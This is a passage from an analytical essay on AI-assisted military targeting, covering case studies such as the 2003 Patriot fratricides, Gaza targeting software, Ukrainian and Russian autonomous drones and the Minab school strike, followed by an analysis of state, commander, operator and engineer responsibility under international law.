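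When software filters the options, the commander may never learn that there were alternatives. This differs from automation bias, in which, as War on the Rocks (2026) points out, the commander sees the alternatives but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Planting errors in the top ten would not reveal the filtering problem, so testers would also have to examine a sample of what the software left out.

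Military decisions were spread among many people long before AI. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that lists 24 stages, from a political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. Software adds more people to that path, such as the engineer who chose the weights, and it can connect several systems so that one program's estimate becomes another's input. Bode proposes that armed forces map each practice on a spectrum from human to machine agency and judge whether it has moved too far. They would judge target nomination more strictly and could accept more machine agency in data processing. The map would be useful, but the spectrum has no units of measurement, so two officers could place the same practice at different points.

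### Why the law still needs a decision-maker

The main legal reply is that machines do not take on legal duties when choices are spread across a team of people and machines. Assaad and Dorsey say that responsibility for complying with the law of armed conflict "cannot be outsourced to technology". If everyone involved could attribute the decision to the team, nobody would have a clear duty to stop a bad attack.

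Bode does not dispute this. In Bode's view, international law must be addressed to humans, and distributed agency makes it harder to find the right ones. The danger is that the law will be applied to the most visible person, who may be the officer with three minutes per target, and not to those who set the pace. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures call for operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who approved the procedures are at fault for the resulting automation bias.

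The two arguments are compatible if armed forces identify a decision-maker for each choice that shapes an attack, not only for the last one. The duty to take precautions can already cover several people. In the example of the 200 buildings, one named officer would approve the weights and the cut-off at ten, a second would choose the district, and a third would decide on each strike. The third officer would also need to be able to look at building number 11, which the cut-off excludes.

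## What does the record of recent wars show?

Outsiders studying a real attack have to work out what the machine did from wreckage, leaks or an official inquiry, whereas researchers running an experiment know which recommendations were wrong. The best-documented attacks differ widely in how much the machine did and in which duty they test.

| Case | What the machine did | What people decided | Main duty at issue |
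|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified two friendly jets as missiles | To fire, or to ready the launchers | Verifying the target |
| Lavender and the Gospel, Gaza | Proposed and ranked people and buildings, according to press accounts | To approve targets and accept a level of civilian deaths | Verification and proportionality |
| Pilot-guided drones, Ukraine | Steered the last seconds of the attack | Which target to hit | Verification before the software takes over |
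| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Chose what to hit, according to Ukrainian investigators | To attack a petrol station with drones nobody could recall | Attacking only military objectives |
| Minab, February 2026 | Carried an outdated entry into a list of recommended targets | To strike, and how fast to prepare | Verifying the target |

### Patriot in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query, got no answer, and had about a minute to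 decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Several safeguards had failed for different reasons. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they also fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was isolated, not that the machine fired by itself.

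A person was therefore in the loop, but had almost nothing to check the machine against. The army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. That seems fair to the crew, and it shifts the question of responsibility to the people who wrote the criteria, the rules and the training.

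In April, the Patriot system also shot down the US Navy F-18 described earlier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If they were all relying on similar radar data, their agreement did little to confirm the identification.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so there may have been millions of occasions when one could observe a friendly aircraft. If there were three million, a false alarm rate of one in a million would still produce three false alarms. The same problem arises when a recogniser searches for a few military vehicles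 in heavy civilian traffic, though the ratio there is far less extreme.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor fit for this war. It recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better data sharing. The equipment and data sharing matter at least as much as the control, because an operator with more authority but no better information would probably have fired too. The board also warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

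The deaths of three coalition aircrew did not directly test the rules on attacks, because those rules protect civilians. But an army uses much the same equipment and procedures to check for airliners, so an air-defence crew that cannot recognise its own side's jets may not recognise a civilian jet either.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used software to help choose targets in Gaza, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous officers. According to press accounts, one program, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and another, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. A person approves the targets from both programs, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

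The most serious claims came from six Israeli intelligence officers and appeared in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

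If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and a check on the target's sex would have caught only the women among them. Not every name led to a strike, so this is not the number of people killed in error. Checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 9,250 hours at the 15 minutes per target assumed earlier for a proper check.

The officers also said that the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. With a fixed allowance, the army judges proportionality before anyone knows what killing a particular militant would achieve. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. The Times report supports the officers' account of the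 allowances, but not their figures for review times or errors.

The army told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, Hindustan Times reports. The army says analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike (Outlook India, 2026).

Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that scores each person works as a target list if officers treat it as one, and a 20-second approval still counts as approval. The substantive disagreement is over how long analysts spent on each review and what else they consulted. Six officers' accounts of their own side's conduct are significant evidence that 20-second reviews happened, but they cannot establish how common such reviews were. The logs that could establish this are not public.

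### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI usually only steers a drone for the final seconds of its flight. A pilot finds a target on the drone's video and marks it, and the software then keeps tracking the target even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so the increase doesn't show what share of strikes use AI. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

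The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a drone guidance module from $150. By the company's own figures, the module makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit its target and adds 10% to 20% to the drone's cost. If those figures are right, each hit costs between 22% and 60% of what it did without the module, which would explain the fast adoption.

More accurate steering may spare some civilians, since a drone that loses its link to the pilot can crash into anything. But if the pilot has mistaken a civilian's van for an army vehicle, accurate steering makes a hit on the van more likely. The pilot therefore has to verify the target before handing over the steering. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if the link fails during that time, the pilot can no longer cancel the attack. The pilot still gives up much less control than when sending out a drone to hunt for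 two hours.

The ministry says that a human decides whether to use the technology, which does not necessarily mean that a human chooses every target. It has been more precise about its new interceptor drones, which chase incoming Shahed attack drones. According to Outlook India, the operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then carries out the attack on its own.

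### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

A drone that chooses its own target can have the same body, camera and computer as one that follows a pilot's choice. On 6 July, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. None was transmitting radio signals. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

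A New York Times investigation published on 24 August concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then picked what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Two contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that resellers sell in Russia, though Nvidia does not (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The data on the computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it had learned to attack.

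This is good evidence, with some gaps. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, the missing antennas alone would prove little, because a drone can fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The code suggests that this one chose a target. But the article also reports that the two drones the American journalists saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the readable code came from those, the conclusion about the drone that killed three people rests partly on its resemblance to them. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this, and the specialists who examined the wreckage were Ukrainian.

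Kateryna Bondar called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she said it would be the first if the findings are confirmed.

The operators had already chosen one petrol station, which left the drone far less to decide than an instruction to hit "any tank within ten kilometres" would have. If they also knew about the propane tanks and wanted to hit them, the American directive might class the drone as semi-autonomous, because an operator would have selected a specific group of targets. If they left the drone to find anything on its target list, it was an autonomous weapon.

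The clearest legal problem is the choice of a petrol station as the target, which came before the software did anything. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and an attacker needs grounds for thinking that this one was making an effective contribution to military action. Even with such grounds, the attacker would have had to consider what exploding propane would do to people in the nearby flats. The drone apparently recognised its target and then failed to fly around a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Better recognition software would therefore not have saved anyone. A pilot watching the video might have seen the people and turned away, though many piloted drones have also hit civilians.

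### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but the government has not accepted blame or released its investigation. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes Bloomberg's findings.

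The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by about 2017, and a football field and bright paint a year later. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

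Staff processed the site and many others through the Maven Smart System, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists, which used to take hours, took minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it raised no alarm. This looks like an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that experiments seldom measure.

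Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, The Free Press Journal reports. The company also said nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Both accounts can be true, because staff may have relied on a check that the software did not perform and that nobody had asked Palantir to build. Palantir added such a check after the strike, and the check has already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

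Other accounts give AI a smaller role. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed early speculation that AI had caused the attack. Maven also contained Anthropic's model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, citing the New York Times, cautions that the school strike did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that uses Claude.

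On the published evidence, AI played a different part in the Minab strike from the one described in the first headlines. Maven seems to have sped up the process and made people more confident that somebody or something else had checked. No published finding shows that software mistook a school for a barracks or ordered the strike. The original error was that people failed to update a record, and armies have made that error without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after several databases had not been updated to show that the embassy had moved.

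Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school. The rules did not require such a review, but it was the step most likely to identify the football field there.

The case for haste was weak. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts, and a large headquarters that knows when a war will start could find that time beforehand. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack. Because this target was a building and could not move, waiting another day to strike it would have had little downside.

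The duty to verify does not require an attacker to be right, and investigators found that the staff were highly confident. That might excuse an officer who had only the database, but it is a poor defence for the United States as a whole, which held its own analyst's note and could have looked at a recent picture. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the failure "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". On the known facts the checks were inadequate, though that does not settle who might be liable.

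### Has automation protected anyone?

Missile defence provides the best evidence that human-autonomy teaming has worked in war. In the same weeks of 2003 that Patriot killed three coalition aircrew, it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot crews left another six missiles alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. People could not have calculated the missiles' paths by hand in time.

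Nobody knows how many lives these interceptions saved. The nine missiles might have landed in empty desert, but a single Scud that Patriot failed to stop in 1991 killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Patriot's 2003 record against missiles also does not have to be traded against its record with jets. Because ballistic missiles fall fast and steeply, unlike jets, a crew could have left the system largely automatic against missiles and demanded more evidence before firing at anything else.

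The evidence from 2026 is less specific. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, an Army report describes Iran's opening attacks on American bases as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War and concludes that defenders intercepted most of them. One drone went undetected and killed six soldiers in Kuwait. Defences on this scale need a lot of automation, but the interception record does not show how much each part of the system contributed.

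It is harder to find evidence that AI has made attacks safer for civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, looked for it in Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
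| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. Even that increase may not be due to Maven. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows which strikes used Maven. The figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they do not show that it increased harm either.

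A strike in Syria shows why better detection may not be enough. In October 2019, as American troops raided the home of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but people still had to judge whether its passengers were fighters, and the detection added that judgement to their work in the middle of a raid. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

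### What secrecy hides

To find out whether AI makes attacks more or less dangerous for civilians, researchers would have to compare similar strikes with and without it. They can't do this for American forces because the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is still classified. According to Airwars, no American official said publicly that machine learning had helped identify the targets of particular strikes until February 2024. Those strikes hit more than 85 targets, and Iraq's government said that these included civilian sites.

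Even a complete list of strikes would leave out the nominated targets that people rejected. If an analyst saw a playground beside a recommended building and removed the building from the list, there would be no strike for journalists to investigate. The public record therefore probably makes human review look worse than it is. A strike on a school full of children was impossible to overlook, but the record also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a wrong strike on an isolated house with no surviving witnesses. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in Iran in 38 days. If half a percent of those were wrong, there were about 65 such mistakes, but outsiders cannot know whether the true number is nearer 5 or 500.

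Officials said in October that the Minab report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still investigating. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon would be free to decide when it is complete. Even if the report is published, it might not resolve much. The Army's report on the soldiers killed in Kuwait is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, and the Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot findings.

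Investigators studying an enemy's weapons depend on the wreckage they recover. They could read the Zaporizhzhia code because it was unencrypted. If Russia encrypts the next version, they may be unable to tell from the wreckage whether the drone or its pilot chose the target.

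## Who is responsible when a human-autonomy team attacks unlawfully?

One unlawful attack can make the state, the individuals who took part and their commanders all liable, each under separate rules of international law. The drone itself cannot be held responsible, a point that the states in the Geneva talks have affirmed, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

### Three kinds of responsibility

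A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out these two elements. Its articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary international law. They do not require intent to break the law, although a particular obligation may. A responsible state must stop the breach and repair the harm, but state responsibility does not itself impose criminal punishment on anyone.

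Individuals can go to prison for war crimes, so prosecutors have to prove what the accused intended and knew. The Rome Statute, which governs whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) may convict, normally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Statute's two main crimes for unlawful attacks are intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Additional Protocol I has similar crimes, but they cover attacks made "wilfully" that cause death or serious injury.

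Commanders can also be guilty because they failed to act against other people's crimes. Spadaro (2023) lists three elements of this command responsibility in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. There must be a superior and a subordinate. The superior must have known about the subordinate's crimes, or the law must treat them as having known. The superior must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes.

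The treaties word the second element differently. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes in the circumstances. ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), the official text of the Protocol's rule, requires that superiors at least had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach. A commander who avoided finding out may therefore be easier to convict under the Rome Statute. Article 87 of the Protocol adds that states must require commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

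### Nine deaths on a farm track

Suppose a state that has joined both treaties is fighting in a neighbouring country. The recogniser on one of its armed drones flags a parked lorry as a rocket launcher. The operator watches the video for 40 seconds, accepts the identification and fires. The lorry is carrying irrigation pipes, and the missile kills nine farm workers.

| Person | What they did | What they knew |
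|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approved the target without asking for another look | The screen showed 91% confidence, and nobody had mentioned earlier errors |
| Brigade commander | Sent the drone to a farming valley, although officials had approved it only for areas largely closed to civilians | Two reports that week described the recogniser flagging farm vehicles; analysts had caught both errors |
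| Reviewing official | Let a software update through without a new legal review | The tests had included no farm vehicles |
| Engineer at the developer | Delivered the update | It had doubled wrong flags on civilian vehicles from 2% to 4%, a figure the engineer put in an appendix |

Nobody wanted to kill civilians, but the attack probably breached the duty to verify the target, because the lorry was not moving and a second drone could have taken a closer look within ten minutes.

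### The operator

The operator thought the lorry was a launcher. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the mental element of the crime. This mistake does, because a person who believes they are attacking a launcher does not intend to attack civilians. The article does not say the mistake has to be reasonable. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the general problem that when someone relies on an algorithm, there may be no human with the state of mind the crime requires.

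The case would be harder if the operator had typed "could be a tractor" to a colleague and then fired. That would be recklessness, or seeing a risk and taking it anyway. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the ICC's judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga as ruling out recklessness under Article 30. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for "wilful" attacks on civilians, so a national court applying the Protocol might convict an operator whom the ICC would acquit. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, cites case law on both sides.

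In the article described in the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Marta Bo argues that even the lower standard would not be met in most human-machine teaming, because autonomy changes what people can perceive. An operator can only disregard a risk they have noticed, and a display reading "91%" makes the risk easier to miss.

The operator might also have had a chance to stop the attack. Suppose the missile flies for 25 seconds, a child steps out from behind the lorry after ten, and the operator could steer the missile into a field but does nothing. Some legal systems treat such an omission like an act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that this approach seems to work only for crimes defined by their result. It therefore fits the Protocol, which requires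 death or injury, better than the Rome Statute, which criminalises directing the attack.

On the original facts, the operator would probably face military discipline at most, and even that could be unfair. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Someone whom others failed to inform does not deserve blame unless that person caused their own ignorance. This operator could have asked for another look but did not know that the recogniser had trouble with farm vehicles.

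### The commander

The commander knew more, and sending the drone into a farming valley after two warnings looks reckless. But the commander did not order an attack on civilians, and had some reason to think the checks were working because the analysts had caught both errors, so the ICC would probably not find intent.

The result might be different if the drone had chosen its own targets. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a time gap between authorising an autonomous attack and its execution, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. That is true of any single target, but a commander may know a good deal about the mission as a whole. If a recogniser wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, and 400 of them are in the area, the chance that it flags at least one is:

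1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

This assumes that the errors are independent, but even a much lower figure would be hard to ignore. A commander who knew the error rate and the volume of traffic, and still activated a drone with enough ammunition to attack everything it flagged, would be aware that strikes on civilian vehicles would occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge could therefore be easier to prove against this commander than against an operator who approved one lorry. The prosecution would still have to show that the commander had directed an attack against civilians, rather than using a weapon that was bad at finding launchers to attack launchers. Courts have sometimes inferred from an indiscriminate attack that it was directed against civilians, but they don't have to.

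Command responsibility does not fill the gap in the original case, because Article 28 requires a crime by the commander's forces, and the operator, who made an honest mistake, committed none. Oddly, the less the operator knew, the safer the commander is from liability, even if it was the commander who failed to pass on the warnings. Both reports were also about faulty software and contained no sign that anyone was about to commit a crime.

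The Protocol leaves more room for discipline, because Article 86 refers to a subordinate's "breach", which is broader than a war crime, and to "penal or disciplinary responsibility". *Duty of Commanders*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, also stresses that commanders' obligations in war go beyond what the ICC can punish. The army could remove this commander for using the drone outside its approved area and withholding the error reports from the operators.

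### Can a drone be a subordinate?

Some lawyers would hold a commander responsible even when the operator is innocent, by treating the machine as the commander's subordinate. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whose view Spadaro discusses, argue that control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers because a commander can withdraw the weapon, direct it, and limit it to a certain area, target or period.

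Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, including howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. In the ICC's case law, control over subordinates means the material ability to prevent or repress their crimes, or to refer those crimes to the authorities. Signs of this control include the power to promote, discipline and investigate people. A commander can delete a drone's software, but doing so doesn't punish anyone or deter other drones.

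Even a court that accepted the analogy would have to find a crime that the commander should have prevented. The drone that fired at the lorry had no intent, so the crime would lack its mental element. Spadaro's reading fits the current text much better. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

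The analogy between autonomous weapons and soldiers appeals to people partly because of how the machines seem to behave. Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This perception may affect how soldiers work with the weapon, but it does not make the analogy correct. Command responsibility is still useful when the people around the machine commit crimes. If operators began approving strikes on vehicles they knew to be civilian, a commander who should have noticed could be guilty under Article 28 in the ordinary way.

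### The official and the engineer

The reviewing official failed to carry out a duty that Article 36 of the Protocol places on the state, and breaching that duty is not a war crime. A prosecutor could try to charge the official with assisting a war crime. But under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime is liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the official's purpose was presumably to get an update out on time. The operator also committed no crime that the official could have assisted.

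Engineers are hard to convict for the same reasons. *War Torts*, an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, concludes that programmers, designers and manufacturers can be directly responsible only if they wilfully contributed to the crime. An engineer who secretly trained the recogniser to label farm lorries as launchers could be guilty, because Article 25 covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. The ICC could not try the company, because its jurisdiction covers only human beings.

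Victims' families might have a better chance in a civil court, where they would not have to prove a guilty mind and the standard of proof is lower. But wartime claims face other barriers. After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the United States and companies involved in the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because federal law bars claims arising from combat.

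### The state

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. The operator, commander and official all belong to its organs, and under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility their conduct counts as the state's even if they exceeded their authority. The commander's decision to ignore the limits on the drone's use therefore does not excuse the state. The ICRC's *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)* similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

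The state's responsibility does not depend on whether the operator or the recogniser chose the target. It also matters little that the engineer works for a private company. *Retaining human responsibility in development and use of AWS* (2022), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that a state is not normally responsible for a developer's conduct unless it directs or adopts that conduct. But a state is responsible for its own failure to review the developer's weapon properly.

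A claimant would still have to prove a breach, since civilian deaths alone do not establish one. Here the state did not send the second drone, used the weapon outside its approved area and skipped a review. It could try to plead an unforeseen malfunction under Article 23, but that defence requires an event beyond the state's control that made compliance materially impossible. A state that assumed the risk cannot use the defence, and the engineer's appendix had disclosed the higher error rate.

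The state would then owe full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. It may also have to give guarantees of non-repetition. For a human-autonomy team, those could matter most, because every drone with the same update will have the same trouble with irrigation pipes until somebody fixes or withdraws the update, whereas a soldier's mistake might never recur.

The main difficulty is collecting on the claim. According to an ICRC casebook, the injured state lacks many of the usual means of getting another state to respect the law because the two are at war. If the nine workers' own government had killed them in a civil war, no other state would be directly injured, though others might invoke a collective interest. SIPRI adds that states rarely pursue a failure such as a missing legal review unless it leads to a more basic breach. A state can also pay without accepting legal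 liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians who died on the airliner.

### No one to blame, or the wrong person?

Four people contributed to nine deaths, and probably none of them committed a war crime. The philosopher Andreas Matthias predicted something like this in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers are usually responsible for defects in their products, but cannot foresee or control a machine that acts unpredictably. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

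Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), he argues that fighting ethically requires someone who can justly be held accountable for each killing. On this view, if no human meets that condition and the machine is not a moral agent, using the weapon is wrong, however accurate it is.

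Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", worries that the wrong person will take the blame. Elish studied accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which public attention centred on the crew, although automation had shaped what the crew could see and do. In the farm strike, the person wrongly blamed would be the operator, whose approval is the most visible human act in the chain.

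Both claims could come true in the same case, though they seem to conflict. A criminal court could acquit everyone because it finds no intent, while the army dismisses the operator, who knew least. The dismissal could even hide the acquittals, since the public would see that the army had punished somebody for the mistake.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, describes his argument as a comparison with human mistakes. Soldiers without machines also kill civilians by accident, and accidents are not war crimes. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the United States disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a war crime, because it found they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

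Heller is right that autonomy did not create this gap, and Sparrow's argument would rule out much ordinary warfare if it required a culprit for every accidental death. But machines can widen the gap. A single analyst doing all the work in the farm strike would have known about the two earlier errors, the untested farm vehicles and the doubled error rate, and firing would have looked reckless. Instead, that knowledge was split among four people, none of whom had all of it.

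States could punish reckless deployment by making it a national offence to knowingly use a weapon outside the conditions of its approval. Prosecutors could then convict a commander without proving an intention to kill civilians. If the offence also covered honest misjudgements, commanders might avoid a new weapon even where it was safer than artillery. Limiting it to people who knew the conditions and ignored them would avoid most of this problem.

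Another option is to hold the state responsible. Crootof proposes "war torts", which would make states liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if no individual committed a crime. This suits failures to which many people in an organisation contributed, and it gives victims' families a better chance of compensation. It does less to deter individual commanders, because taxpayers pay the compensation.

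A third approach is to give designers and reviewers their own duties. SIPRI reports the view that states have a "meta-responsibility" to set up a chain of command in which people can meet their obligations, with new roles if necessary. For the farm strike, the most useful rule would require the engineer to report any rise in wrong flags to a named official, who would have to stop the update or warn every unit using it. Breaking that rule would be easy to prove, and with a warning, the operator would have known what to look for.

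### What the team has to record

None of these remedies works without evidence of who knew what. Lewis (2022), in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, argues that after an attack the state's own people must be able to establish which humans did what, in what circumstances, and whether the system performed as they had expected. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, recommends tamper-resistant records of every input and decision, signed legal reviews, and a "responsibility matrix" in each system's logs that links every stage of its life to identifiable people. For the farm strike, that would mean keeping at least the following:

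| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the operator see, and for how long? | A timed recording of the screen, including the confidence score and any warnings |
| Why did the recogniser flag the lorry? | The sensor data and a copy of the exact software version and settings |
| Who had approved this use? | The signed review, its conditions and the decision on each update |
| What did the commander know? | Error reports, with proof of who received and opened them |
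| Who chose the area and the pace of work? | Named and timed orders |
| Whom did the missile kill? | Images from after the strike, and accounts from witnesses and hospitals |

A log that contains only the operator's click would omit every earlier human act in the chain. The team should also log the recommendations that people rejected. Without them, nobody could show that the recogniser had already misidentified farm vehicles as launchers twice that week. The Senate committee's proposed recording rule for autonomous weapons would help with the second question but not the others.

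### Opaque software and secret files

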